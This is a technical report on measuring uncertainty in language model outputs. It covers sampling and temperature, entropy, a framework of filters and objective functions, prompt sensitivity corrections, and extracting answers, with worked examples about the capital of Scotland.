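# Measuring uncertainty in language model outputs: choosing what to vary, how to compare answers and which measure fits the task

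## Where uncertainty enters between a request and the reading of its answer

Uncertainty quantification attempts to measure how easily a language model's answer could have been different. A large language model is a program that continues the text it receives, one small piece at a time. It may give different answers when asked the same question twice or when the question is slightly reworded, and two people may disagree about what a single answer means. Researchers have proposed dozens of scores for this variation. Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested 21 of them in *The Origins of Stochasticity* and found that how well a score worked depended on the task and on how the model generated its text.

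Part of the difficulty is that scores all called "uncertainty" measure different things. In *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation*, Herbold and Lemmerich (2026) try to describe them in common terms. They follow a request from the moment someone has a question in mind to the moment someone reads the answer, and mark where chance can enter.

### How a model turns a prompt into text

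Models read and write in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. One vocabulary that OpenAI uses has 199,997 tokens. *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes how a model writes one token at a time. The model computes each token's probability of coming next, given the prompt and everything it has written so far. A selection rule then picks one token and appends it to the text, and the cycle repeats until the rule picks a special end marker or the text reaches a length limit.

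Chance comes in through the selection rule. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so in principle a given prompt yields the same text every time. Random sampling draws a token according to the probabilities, so a token with probability 0.2 comes up in about one draw out of five. A setting called temperature, written T, reshapes the probabilities before the draw. If p(v) is the original probability of token v, the new one is

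p_T(v) = p(v)^(1/T) / Σ_w p(w)^(1/T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. At T = 1 nothing changes. At T = 0.5 each probability gets squared and rescaled, so a choice between 0.6 and 0.4 becomes one between 0.69 and 0.31. At T = 2 the same choice flattens to 0.55 and 0.45. As T approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding. Herbold and Lemmerich remark that choosing a temperature effectively means using a different language model, and it is worth taking them literally: an uncertainty figure without its temperature is incomplete.

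In *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026) give an example of how the selection rule can change the answer. They asked Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, who voiced Gomez in the television cartoons based on *The Addams Family*. The model always gave the correct answer, John Astin, under greedy decoding, but sometimes answered Ted Cassidy under temperature sampling.

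The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the earlier ones already in place. For a prompt x and an output y of n tokens,

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Suppose a model, given a question about the capital of France, assigns probability 0.5 to "It" as the first token, 0.8 to "is" as the second and 0.9 to "Paris" as the third, and is then certain to add a full stop and end. The text "It is Paris." has probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36. Since no factor exceeds 1, extra tokens cannot raise the product, so long answers tend to have low probabilities whatever their content. The 0.36 also applies only to this exact wording, and the answer "Paris" on its own has a separate probability.

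Outsiders can't always see a model's token probabilities. OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, tells developers to remove the temperature and token-probability settings from any request in which the model reasons before answering. GPT-6 Astra always reasons, so an outside analyst has to estimate its probabilities from repeated answers. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 also restricts temperature, rejecting any value except the default, according to the documentation for LiteLLM, a tool that forwards requests to many companies' models.

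### From an intention to a prompt, an output and a reading

Uncertainty can enter when someone turns a request into a prompt. A person who wants to know the capital of Scotland might type "What is the capital of Scotland?", "Which city serves as the capital of Scotland?" or just "capital scotland", perhaps without thinking about the choice. Prompts for the same request can also differ in language, formatting, typing errors and any standing system instructions. An automated agent that writes its own prompts can vary them in the same ways. Herbold and Lemmerich denote the resulting prompt by X. Prompt uncertainty, which other authors call prompt sensitivity, is the variation in answers caused by different wordings of the same request.

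In the second stage, the model turns the prompt into an output, Y. Even if the prompt's wording is fixed, random token sampling can produce different outputs, such as "The capital of Scotland is Edinburgh", "It is Edinburgh" or "Glasgow". This variation is called output uncertainty, and most published scores measure it.

Next, a reader may draw a conclusion from the output, an annotator may assign it a category, or a second language model may grade it. The result is the interpretation, Z. Interpretation uncertainty is variation in how a human or a model reads or judges one fixed output. For example, one grader may accept the misspelling "Edinborough" while another marks it wrong. The choice of grader also contributes to this uncertainty, since it often depends on who is available.

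Each stage depends on the ones before it, so the probability of one complete course of events is again a product:

p(x, y, z) = p(x) · p(y | x) · p(z | x, y)

If a person who wants to know the capital of Scotland types "capital scotland" 20% of the time, the model answers that prompt with "Glasgow" 40% of the time, and a grader marks "Glasgow" as correct 5% of the time, the probability of all three happening is 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.004.

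Interpretation uncertainty, where an answer can be read in more than one way, is easy to confuse with input ambiguity, where the question can. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) uses the example "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film, so the question is ambiguous before any model has answered it. A model that samples both names will show spread in its output, even though the prompt never changed and every reader agrees on who Sterling Holloway is. An ambiguous question has one wording that fits several intentions, which also distinguishes it from prompt uncertainty, where the same intention can be worded in several ways.

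How much a question's ambiguity affects the output depends on the model. Tang and colleagues distinguish world ambiguity, the number of correct answers a question has, from model ambiguity, the number of those answers a given model can produce. If a small model's training data covered only the 2016 film, its answers may not vary even though the question is ambiguous.

The terms vary across the literature. Taparia and colleagues use "input ambiguity" for the disagreement among a model's answers to five paraphrases of one question. In this report, that disagreement is prompt uncertainty, which can be high even when the question is perfectly clear.

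### Why the labels "aleatoric" and "epistemic" drop out

Much of the literature sorts uncertainty by whether anyone could reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty would remain no matter how much data was added. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (2024) gives the example of a fair coin toss, which no model can predict, whatever its complexity or training data. An ambiguous question also counts as aleatoric under this scheme. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, such as a fact missing from the training data, and more data should shrink it.

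The distinction between reducible (epistemic) and irreducible uncertainty is not clear-cut. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, describe a learner that has narrowed a yes-or-no problem down to two hypotheses, that the answer is always yes or that it is always no. One school defines epistemic uncertainty by how strongly the remaining hypotheses disagree, which puts it at its maximum here. Another defines it by how many hypotheses remain, which puts it close to zero. In conversation, the uncertainty from an underspecified question looks irreducible but becomes reducible if the model can ask the user what they meant. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the split a modelling convention rather than a property of the data.

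Herbold and Lemmerich drop the labels for mostly practical reasons: the distinction is not always clear, many applications don't need it, and researchers who do draw it generally compute the underlying probabilities and entropies the same way for both. Ou and colleagues also find the pair too crude, but they replace it with four sources of uncertainty: the input, the model's parameters, the token probabilities and the decoding. Their list stops at the output and so leaves out the reader, whereas Herbold and Lemmerich include the reader and hold the parameters fixed.

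We can know that variation in an answer arose at the output stage without knowing whether it reflects missing knowledge or an unclear request. That distinction would help in deciding whether to look the fact up or ask what the request meant. But isolating the part due to missing knowledge has proved hard. To try this, Taparia and colleagues fine-tuned five copies of a model with different random seeds and measured how far the copies disagreed. On trivia questions, this disagreement was no better than chance at picking out wrong answers for either of the two models they tested.

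### Surprise and entropy

Nearly every method uses the negative log-likelihood of a text, −ln p(y | x), which is the natural logarithm of its probability with the sign reversed. It measures how surprising the text is. The value is zero for a text that was certain to appear and rises as the probability falls. Logarithms turn products into sums, so the value for a text is the sum of the values for its tokens. For "It is Paris." that gives 0.69 + 0.22 + 0.11 = 1.02. Because the sum grows with length, many methods divide it by the number of tokens.

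Entropy is the average surprise over everything that could have happened:

H = −Σ p ln p

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A fair coin has an entropy of ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.33, and a coin with two heads has zero. For n outcomes the maximum is ln n, which occurs when all of them are equally likely.

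Negative log-likelihood describes a particular answer, while entropy describes the whole range of answers the model might have given to the prompt. Xia and colleagues similarly distinguish confidence in one response from uncertainty about an input.

### What people do with the score

The simplest way to use an uncertainty score is to set a threshold above which the system withholds the model's answer and prints "I do not know". The system can also pass the case to a person before anyone acts on it, which is the use Gillis and Trappenberg have in mind for medical diagnosis and self-driving cars, or ask the user a question. Tang and colleagues estimate the set of answers that a model can reliably reproduce, and use the size of that set to choose between answering, asking and abstaining.

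*Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models recognise ambiguous questions as ambiguous but still rarely ask for clarification. This may be changing, since OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as more likely to ask where its earlier models would have made an assumption.

All of these uses need a score that is higher for wrong answers than for right ones. The usual test is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting half. Suppose two wrong answers score 0.9 and 0.4, and two right ones score 0.5 and 0.1. The wrong answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can't be used to decide where to put the threshold.

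Taparia and colleagues sampled five answers to each question and computed semantic entropy, which is entropy over groups of answers that share a meaning. How well it identified wrong answers varied a good deal. The AUROC was 0.73 for Llama 3 8B on trivia questions but 0.38 for Gemma 3 27B on school mathematics problems. The second result is worse than guessing, because answers tended to vary less when the model was wrong than when it was right.

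A result like that is possible because these scores measure how much answers vary, not whether they are wrong. Answers can vary for harmless reasons. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) lists three: the question may be ambiguous or open-ended, or the same answer may have many wordings. In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) give the example "What is it called when you mix up the letters of a word?", to which both "dyslexia" and "anagram" are valid answers. A model that alternates between them gets a high uncertainty score without being wrong. Across their data, error rates rose clearly with semantic entropy when a question had one reading, but only weakly when it had several. They estimate that even in TriviaQA, a standard trivia test not designed to include ambiguity, about 16% of questions are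 ambiguous.

A model can also be wrong without its answers varying. When Taparia and colleagues asked Gemma 3 27B for Walter Matthau's first film, it consistently named *The Gangster*, while the answer key gives *The Kentuckian*. No score based on disagreement can catch an error that repeats in every sample. Spread is still a useful sign of error. When Taparia and colleagues sorted trivia questions by both prompt and output uncertainty, the model failed on 83% of those that ranked high on both, but it still failed on 17% of those that ranked low on both.

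### How uncertain is the model about the capital of Scotland?

Take one fixed prompt asking for the capital of Scotland, and suppose that sampling at temperature 1 can produce exactly four outputs.

| Output | Probability | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| "Edinburgh" | 0.3 | 1.20 |
| "It is Edinburgh." | 0.2 | 1.61 |
| "The capital of Scotland is Edinburgh." | 0.1 | 2.30 |
| "Glasgow" | 0.4 | 0.92 |

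The numbers are invented, and later calculations use them again. The most probable text is the wrong answer, "Glasgow", because all of its probability is on one wording, while Edinburgh's is split among three.

If each string counts as a separate answer, there are four outcomes, "Glasgow" is the most probable, and the entropy is 1.28 nats. If only the city matters, there are two outcomes, Edinburgh at 0.6 and Glasgow at 0.4, and the entropy is 0.67 nats. The model and the probabilities in the table are the same in both calculations, and neither figure is more correct. A programmer whose software accepts only a bare city name has good reason to use the first figure, and a tourist has good reason to use the second.

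The answer depends just as much on what is allowed to vary. Under greedy decoding the output is always "Glasgow", so the entropy is zero even though the output is wrong. At temperature 0.5 the four probabilities, in the table's order, become 0.30, 0.13, 0.03 and 0.53 (each output starts with a different token, so the first draw determines the rest). This makes Glasgow the more likely city, whereas at temperature 1 it was Edinburgh. The prompt can also vary. If half of all users type "capital scotland" and that wording always produces "Edinburgh", the chance that a user sees "Glasgow" at temperature 1 falls from 0.4 to 0.2. The result also depends on who grades the outputs. At temperature 1, a grader who accepts only the one word "Edinburgh" passes 30% of the outputs to the original prompt, and one who also accepts full sentences passes 60%.

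Answering "how uncertain is the model?" requires two decisions. One is which parts of the process stay fixed and which vary. Herbold and Lemmerich express this decision with a rule they call a filter. The other is when two texts count as the same, which they express with an objective function. The filter comes first because it determines which texts there are to compare.

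## Deciding what to hold fixed and what to vary

Herbold and Lemmerich use a single sampling tree to represent everything that could happen between an intention and the reading of an answer. A filter then selects the part of the tree that a measurement covers.

### The sampling tree

The tree starts from an empty text. Each branch adds one token and is labeled with that token's probability given everything before it. The prompt comes first, then the output, then the interpretation, and each ends with a marker.

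Suppose half of all users type "What is the capital of Scotland?", the other half type "capital scotland", and a grader writes "correct" or "incorrect" after reading the output. Using the invented probabilities from the earlier example, and drawing each whole text as one branch, the tree looks like this:

- "What is the capital of Scotland?" (0.5)
  - "Edinburgh" (0.3): correct (1)
  - "It is Edinburgh." (0.2): correct (0.8), incorrect (0.2)
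  - "The capital of Scotland is Edinburgh." (0.1): correct (0.8), incorrect (0.2)
  - "Glasgow" (0.4): incorrect (1)
- "capital scotland" (0.5)
  - "Edinburgh" (1): correct (1)

The probability of a path is still the product of the probabilities of its steps. For example, the path from the full question to "It is Edinburgh." and then to the verdict "incorrect" has probability 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.02.

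The drawing leaves out the points in the middle of a text, such as the question followed by "It is". These points also belong to the tree and make it enormous. With a vocabulary of 199,997 tokens, there are about 40 billion possible sequences of just two tokens.

### Six filters

A filter is a function f that gives every sequence v in the tree a whole number: 0, 1, 2 and so on. Zero leaves the sequence out and 1 admits it. Higher numbers count it more than once, which is useful when the same text turns up in several samples. Herbold and Lemmerich define these six:

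| Filter | Sequences it admits | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix | All that begin with a given text | What can happen from here on? |
| Suffix | All that end with a given text | How often does the process end up here? |
| Single-token | All that match a given text except perhaps in the last token | How uncertain was the choice of this token? |
| Fixed-length | All with exactly n tokens | What can the text be after n tokens? |
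| End-of-output | All that stop at the end-of-output marker | Which complete outputs are possible? |
| Composite | All that pass several filters at once | For example, which complete outputs can this prompt produce? |

A composite filter multiplies its parts, f(v) = f¹(v) · f²(v), so a zero from either one excludes the sequence.

Most analyses need a composite filter, because a prefix filter alone admits too much. A prefix filter set to the full question admits "It", "It is" and every other unfinished output, as well as finished outputs with a verdict attached. Multiplying it by the end-of-output filter leaves the four complete outputs. The prefix should also include the end-of-prompt marker. Without it, "capital scotland" would also admit the longer prompt "capital scotland population".

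The fixed-length filter counts tokens from the start of the prompt, so it makes most sense with one fixed prompt. If each word is a token, the first four tokens include "Edinburgh" when the prompt is "capital scotland" followed by its marker, but they include only "What is the capital" with the other prompt.

Combining filters can also remove the alternatives being compared. To get the probability of an output's last token, Herbold and Lemmerich suggest adding a single-token filter to an end-of-output filter. But the combined filter allows only the end marker in last place, so it excludes the other tokens needed for the comparison. The single-token filter must be used without the end-of-output filter here.

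A separate estimation filter determines which of the admitted sequences the analyst examines, such as the most probable tokens at each step or a few random samples.

### How likely is a given outcome?

An analyst who wants to know how often users see "Glasgow", whatever they typed, can use a suffix filter, which fixes the end of the sequence and leaves the beginning open. A prefix filter would not work because the prompts differ.

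In the small tree, the suffix "Glasgow" has a total probability of 0.2, as in the earlier example, and the one-word output "Edinburgh" has 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.65. The analyst has to add these products without rescaling them. Rescaling them to sum to 1 would instead give the share of the outcome that came from each prompt. For example, "capital scotland" accounts for 77% of the one-word "Edinburgh" outputs.

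The suffix should also start at the end-of-output marker. Some vocabularies might split "incorrect" into "in" and "correct", and a search for verdicts ending in "correct" would then also count "incorrect" verdicts. With the suffix starting at that marker, the probability of a "correct" verdict in the whole tree is 0.77.

### From the kind of uncertainty to the filter

| Kind of uncertainty | Held fixed | Allowed to vary | Filter |
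|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Decoding | Wording of the request | Set of prompts × end-of-output |
| Output | Prompt | Tokens of the output | Prefix (prompt) × end-of-output |
| Interpretation | Prompt and output | Reading of the output | Prefix (prompt and output) × end-of-interpretation |

Herbold and Lemmerich spell out the filters for prompts and outputs. The filter for interpretation follows from their definitions, except that it should admit only sequences that stop at the first end-of-interpretation marker. They pad finished sequences by repeating that marker, so a filter that admits every sequence ending in it would count the same verdict again at every greater length.

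For prompt uncertainty, the filter admits a sequence if it begins with any prompt from a chosen set. (The printed formula uses the same letter for the prompt and the sequence being tested, but the intention is clear.) The filter is the same whether an analyst varies only the wording or varies the sampling too. Decoding instead changes the tree's probabilities, and under greedy decoding each prompt leads to only one output. A report of prompt uncertainty therefore has to give both the filter and the decoding settings.

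Taparia and colleagues measured prompt and output uncertainty separately. They sampled five answers to each unchanged question. They also had GPT-5-nano write five paraphrases of the question and took one greedy answer to each. On trivia questions, disagreement between the answers to the paraphrases predicted errors better for Gemma 3 27B, with an AUROC of 0.76 against 0.64 for repeated sampling. For Llama 3 8B, repeated sampling was slightly better, at 0.73 against 0.71. They warn that the two scores don't add up to total uncertainty, because an ambiguous prompt can also make sampling more variable.

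Asking the same grader again may not reveal interpretation uncertainty. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Choi and colleagues (2026) ran a pilot in which a model graded 20 responses twice and gave identical scores both times. That would yield a perfect reliability coefficient however bad the grader was. They instead had the model grade 210 responses under three phrasings of the scoring instruction, with the responses and the checklist held fixed. The wording of a model grader's instructions is therefore another thing to fix or vary.

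### Which wordings belong in the set

Someone has to choose the set of prompts for the prompt filter. Yang, Hao and colleagues offer a simple test in *Understanding the Sources of Uncertainty for Large Language and Multimodal Models*. Any change that affects the correct answer belongs to the question itself, so only changes that don't affect it count as variations.

Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, applies a similar rule to scoring instructions. A paraphrase that adds a criterion changes what is being measured, so including it inflates the measured error. Near-identical paraphrases understate the error. Kishore recommends fixing the scoring criteria, then varying features such as the order of the descriptions, the role assigned to the model and the output format. Kishore also recommends having two experts confirm that the versions are equivalent.

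The choice of what to vary can decide the result. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, with 10 prompts and 100 samples per prompt. Differences between prompts explained 36% of the variance in how original the ideas were. But some prompts changed the strategy, such as one that told the model it was the most creative person on the planet. Rewording, reordering or misspelling the basic prompt barely changed originality. The 36% therefore mostly reflects changes of strategy and is a poor measure of how much an accidental choice of words matters.

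The prompts also need weights, and usually nobody knows how often real users choose each wording. Equal weights are a common default. In the small tree, they give "Glasgow" a probability of 0.2, but if only a fifth of users typed "capital scotland", the probability would be 0.32.

### Combining the stages and paying for it

An analyst can let all three stages vary in one experiment. Five prompts with ten outputs each make 50 generations, and grading each output three times adds 150 verdicts. If a model does the grading, that's 200 calls for one question.

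The same data can serve several measurements. The ten outputs to one prompt show output uncertainty, and the three verdicts on one output show interpretation uncertainty. Three verdicts are very few, though. If each can only be "correct" or "incorrect", the estimated entropy is either 0 or 0.64 nats. It also helps to have the same three graders read all 50 outputs, because otherwise a strict grader is hard to tell apart from a bad batch of outputs.

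Where to add calls depends on the aim. Kishore works through simulated data in which language models score 120 pieces of student writing. He uses a generalizability coefficient, which is the share of variance in the final scores that comes from real differences between the pieces rather than from the choice of prompt, model or run.

| Prompts × models × runs | Calls per piece | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
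| 1 × 1 × 1 | 1 | 0.74 |
| 1 × 1 × 5 | 5 | 0.78 |
| 4 × 1 × 1 | 4 | 0.84 |
| 2 × 2 × 1 | 4 | 0.88 |
| 4 × 3 × 1 | 12 | 0.93 |
| 4 × 3 × 5 | 60 | 0.94 |

Repeating the same prompt on the same model helps little, because it averages out only the randomness of sampling. Kishore chose the size of each source of error, so the table illustrates the arithmetic but isn't evidence about any real model.

A test on AILuminate, a real safety benchmark, supports this. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) reports that using three prompts and three judges cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost of the basic design. Using five prompts, three judges and eight repetitions cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the cost of the basic design.

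Both results are about getting a precise average score. Repeats matter more when the goal is to measure the variation itself, because only they show how much answers vary when the wording stays the same.

### Mistaking chance for prompt sensitivity

Suppose a model answers "Edinburgh" 60% of the time and "Glasgow" 40% of the time, however the question is worded. An analyst samples one answer to each of five paraphrases and reports any disagreement as prompt sensitivity. The chance of seeing both cities is 1 − 0.6⁵ − 0.4⁵, or 91%, the same as if the analyst had sent the unchanged prompt five times.

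Repeating the prompt unchanged is the obvious control. *Compared to What?* (2026) includes it among several baselines for judging whether a change to a prompt matters. Its main baseline is a paraphrase that alters a similar share of the tokens, which tests whether a particular edit has a larger effect than ordinary rewording.

Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, measured how large the mistake can be. They studied models that judge which of two answers is better, and defined the effect of wording as the difference between two probabilities:

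prompt effect = P(two calls with randomly chosen prompts disagree) − P(two calls with the same prompt disagree)

In a control test, a Qwen model received byte-for-byte identical inputs under different prompt labels, so the true effect was zero. With two calls per prompt and answer order, the usual calculation gave an effect of 0.041, which fell to −0.005 after correction.

The error arises because the usual calculation also compares each call with itself. A call always agrees with itself, so every prompt looks more consistent than it is, and the calculation attributes the missing disagreement to the wording. Feng and colleagues count only pairs of different calls, which requires at least two calls per prompt. For K prompts, two answer orders and R calls in each combination, they show that the uncorrected figure is too high on average by

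(K − 1) / (2KR) × P(two identical calls disagree)

With six prompts and four calls, about a tenth of the random disagreement is counted as an effect of the prompt, which is enough to change a comparison between models. On 50 test items, Qwen3.6 looked more sensitive to wording than Gemma 3 (0.025 against 0.019), but after correcting for the random disagreement it looked less sensitive (0.005 against 0.018). This reversal is well supported for those 50 items, but the interval that allows for a different choice of items just includes zero.

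Random sampling can also hide sensitivity to wording. *JudgeSense* (2026) compares a judge's agreement across paraphrases with its agreement across repeats of one prompt. If the repeats already disagree a lot, paraphrasing can lower agreement only a little further, so the measured effect of rewording shrinks towards zero.

Lowering the temperature changes what is being measured. Suppose one wording yields "Edinburgh" 60% of the time and another yields it 40% of the time, and both yield "Glasgow" otherwise. At temperature 1, two calls with randomly chosen wordings disagree 50% of the time and two calls with the same wording disagree 48% of the time, so the prompt effect is 0.02. Under greedy decoding, the first wording always yields "Edinburgh" and the second always yields "Glasgow". Calls with the same wording never disagree, so the prompt effect rises to 0.5.

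Feng and colleagues found this pattern in practice. When they lowered Qwen's temperature from 1 to 0, the chance that identical calls disagreed fell from 0.354 to 0.006, while the corrected prompt effect rose from 0.011 to 0.054. The uncorrected effect was 0.055 at both temperatures, so it did not reflect the change.

Prompt uncertainty under greedy decoding is therefore informative about a system that will run with greedy decoding. For a system that will run at temperature 1, measuring at temperature 1, with repeats and the correction, is better. Some repeats are worthwhile even at temperature 0, because parallel processing and request batching can still make outputs differ, as Haase and colleagues note.

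### Other lists of sources

Several recent papers divide uncertainty by its cause instead of by what the experimenter varied. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists input, reasoning, parameter and prediction uncertainty. Its prediction uncertainty is variation across sampling runs, which this report calls output uncertainty. Its input uncertainty comes from an ambiguous or incomplete prompt, such as "What is the capital of this country?", but the methods it lists for input uncertainty include paraphrasing. This blurs input ambiguity with prompt uncertainty, which a paraphrase test alone can't tell apart.

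If the model writes out its reasoning, the sampling tree does not need a separate category for it, because the reasoning is the first part of the output. A prefix filter that ends where the reasoning ends would show how much the final answer still varies once the reasoning is fixed.

*Uncertainty Profiles for LLMs* (Guo, Tsai and Lin, 2025) proposes four types of uncertainty (surface-form, aleatoric, epistemic and operational) and an estimator for each. A model paraphrases a question, clarifies it, answers it and checks its answer, and repeats these steps several times. The surface-form score is the average difference in wording between the question and its paraphrases. It doesn't use the answers, so it can't show whether rewording the question changed them. On three benchmarks, the score's AUROC for finding questions that the model often got wrong was between 0.50 and 0.61.

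Guo and colleagues' epistemic score, the entropy of the checked answers, did much better, at 0.87 to 0.96. But the paraphrase, the clarification and the sampling had all varied by the time it was computed. The score is clearly useful for finding difficult questions, but the experiment can't show that it measures only epistemic uncertainty. They acknowledge that their estimators may not completely separate the sources of uncertainty.

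Yang and colleagues come closest to Herbold and Lemmerich, because they name the factors that vary and divide the total entropy among them. In one example, a model that can read images is asked which of two objects is bigger, and the experimenters vary the question's phrasing and whether it identifies the objects by colour, shape or position. Each factor corresponds to something the experimenters did, so another researcher can check what the entropy figure includes.

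Xia and colleagues sort methods by how they calculate a score. Their general workflow for methods that compare or group answers has the model respond to paraphrases of the input. Semantic entropy needs only repeated answers to one unchanged prompt. Following the general workflow with sampling switched on mixes prompt uncertainty with output uncertainty.

### What the framework leaves out

Herbold and Lemmerich assume that people and models produce text from left to right, one token at a time. This suits most language models, but people go back and edit their prompts, and a reader may form a judgement all at once. Herbold and Lemmerich suggest letting a single point in the tree stand for a whole passage, or allowing the order of the tree to differ from the order of writing, but they don't develop either idea.

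The framework also treats each model as fixed, so the five fine-tuned copies that Taparia and colleagues compared would need five different trees. Herbold and Lemmerich point out that one could make every probability depend on the model's parameters as well, which would let the framework account for training. In practice, companies update their models without notice. Kishore advises recording the version and the date of access and keeping the raw outputs.

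The framework also leaves out confidence stated in words. If a model writes "Edinburgh, and I am 90% sure", the tree contains the probability of that sentence, but the framework doesn't use the 90%. Herbold and Lemmerich consider this omission reasonable because models tend to be overconfident. But it excludes one of the easiest measures to obtain, since a stated confidence requires only one call and no access to token probabilities.

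## Comparing answers by their form

After a filter determines which texts to compare, an objective function o(v, v′) scores how closely two of them match. In syntactic matching, this function compares only their form. The strictest version returns 1 if the texts are identical and 0 otherwise. Looser versions first remove differences that don't matter for the task, such as spacing, the words around an answer or the order of arguments in a line of code.

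A looser rule merges some of the stricter rule's groups, which can lower entropy but never raise it. The lower entropy value doesn't necessarily predict errors better.

### Identical strings

Herbold and Lemmerich use the objective function to adjust the probability of each text. With a filter that simply admits or excludes texts, the adjusted probability of a text v is

P(v) = Σ o(v, v′) · p(v′) / Σ o(v′, v″) · p(v″)

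The numerator sums over every admitted text v′, and the denominator sums over every pair of admitted texts. If o requires identical strings, v matches only itself, so the numerator is p(v) and the denominator is the total probability of all admitted texts. The probabilities of the four outputs about the capital of Scotland add up to 1, so dividing by their total doesn't change them.

Here p has to be the probability of the whole text. The printed formula instead uses the probability of the last step into it. In the Scotland example everything after the first token is certain, so that last step always has probability 1. The four outputs would come out equally likely, with an entropy of ln 4, or 1.39 nats. (Herbold and Lemmerich later multiply the adjusted values along a path, but this doesn't help, because the end-of-output filter gives every unfinished text a value of zero.)

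With whole-text probabilities, the entropy is 1.28 nats, as before. The choice between Edinburgh and Glasgow accounts for 0.67 of this, and the wording accounts for the other 0.61. The wording part is that large because 60% of outputs name Edinburgh, and the entropy over their three wordings is 1.01. Nearly half of the total therefore comes from differences that don't matter to a tourist.

The gap can be much larger in practice. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) gave five models each multiple-choice question ten times at temperature 0. One task asked for the funniest edit of a band or film name. GPT-4o didn't produce ten identical strings for any question in that task, but it chose the same option all ten times for 95.2% of them. On college mathematics, it again didn't produce ten identical strings for any question, and it chose the same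 option all ten times for only 50%. Comparing strings would give the two tasks the same score, although the answers were far less stable in mathematics.

These are old models, and the amount of variation depends on the task. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) reports that only 1% to 7% of outputs differed as strings under greedy decoding. When a model judged whether the outputs were equivalent, over 99% counted as stable.

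### Normalised strings and extracted answers

Normalising a string means rewriting it in a standard form before comparing it, usually by lower-casing it and removing extra spaces and punctuation. *TinyV* (2025) lists correct mathematical answers that a rule-based checker rejected because the strings had not been normalised, such as "f(x)=2x" where the answer key had "f(x) = 2 x". Normalising too much can also cause errors, since deleting all punctuation turns 1.5 into 15.

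Removing capitals and full stops leaves the entropy in the Scotland example at 1.28 nats, because "edinburgh", "it is edinburgh" and "the capital of scotland is edinburgh" are still three different strings.

Extracting the final answer helps. A rule that keeps only the last city in each output lowers the entropy to 0.67, but it would misread "Edinburgh, not Glasgow" as Glasgow.

Mistakes in extracting answers can ruin an experiment. *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices* (2026) describes a common rule for multiple-choice questions that takes the last capital letter in the output. It works for "The answer is C." but picks up a stray letter from a long justification. Under this rule, three systems scored below 25%, the score expected from guessing on four-option questions. A more careful parser fixed most of the problem but still left 227 of one system's answers unmatched. A small language model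 found a definite choice in 65 of them.

A parser can also fail for one model and work for the others. In *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026), a strict parser accepted only lines that began with "DECISION:". It could not read 13.2% of the outputs from one fine-tuned model, which had switched to an equivalent label. A second parser that accepted a few more labels cut this to 0.5%. For 12 frontier models, the two parsers did equally well.

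The entropy depends on how unreadable answers are handled. Suppose seven of ten samples yield "Edinburgh" and the parser can't read the other three. Dropping those three gives an entropy of zero. Putting them in one group gives 0.61 nats, and putting each in its own group gives 0.94. An analyst should report how many answers were unreadable and which rule was applied to them.

### Counting how often the final answer changes

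In *When Models Hesitate*, Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026) measure uncertainty using only extracted answers. They sample five outputs for one prompt at temperature 0.7, extract a final answer from each and compute the entropy of the answers, which they call answer instability. The score is zero if all five agree, 0.50 nats for a four-to-one split, 0.67 for three-to-two and 1.61 for five different answers. They mark the majority answer as right or wrong.

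The experiment tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 130 prompts, giving 520 pairs of prompt and model. The prompts were school mathematics problems, multiple-choice questions and instructions with a constraint, such as writing a sentence about the weather without any digits.

| Five samples | Pairs | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agree | 421 | 40 | 9.5% |
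| Some disagree | 99 | 61 | 61.6% |

Any disagreement was a strong warning sign. Even so, 40 of the 101 errors came with full agreement.

The AUROC was 0.66 for multiple choice, 0.68 for mathematics and 0.96 for the constraints. The last figure is less impressive than it looks because the extracted "answer" for those prompts was whether the output met the constraint, as determined by a program. A system that can run this program can check directly whether an output is correct and doesn't need an uncertainty score.

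Arana and colleagues compare their score with a version of semantic entropy that also groups answers by exact match after normalisation, so the comparison can't show whether grouping by meaning would help on structured tasks. They acknowledge that the two scores are functionally equivalent on these tasks, but conclude that grouping by meaning adds little because their score did about as well as semantic entropy.

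They also tried asking again, with an instruction to reason step by step, whenever the samples disagreed. This raised accuracy from 80.6% to 92.3%. Asking again about the same number of randomly chosen prompts helped much less, so disagreement was a good guide to which prompts would benefit.

### Symbolic equality in mathematics

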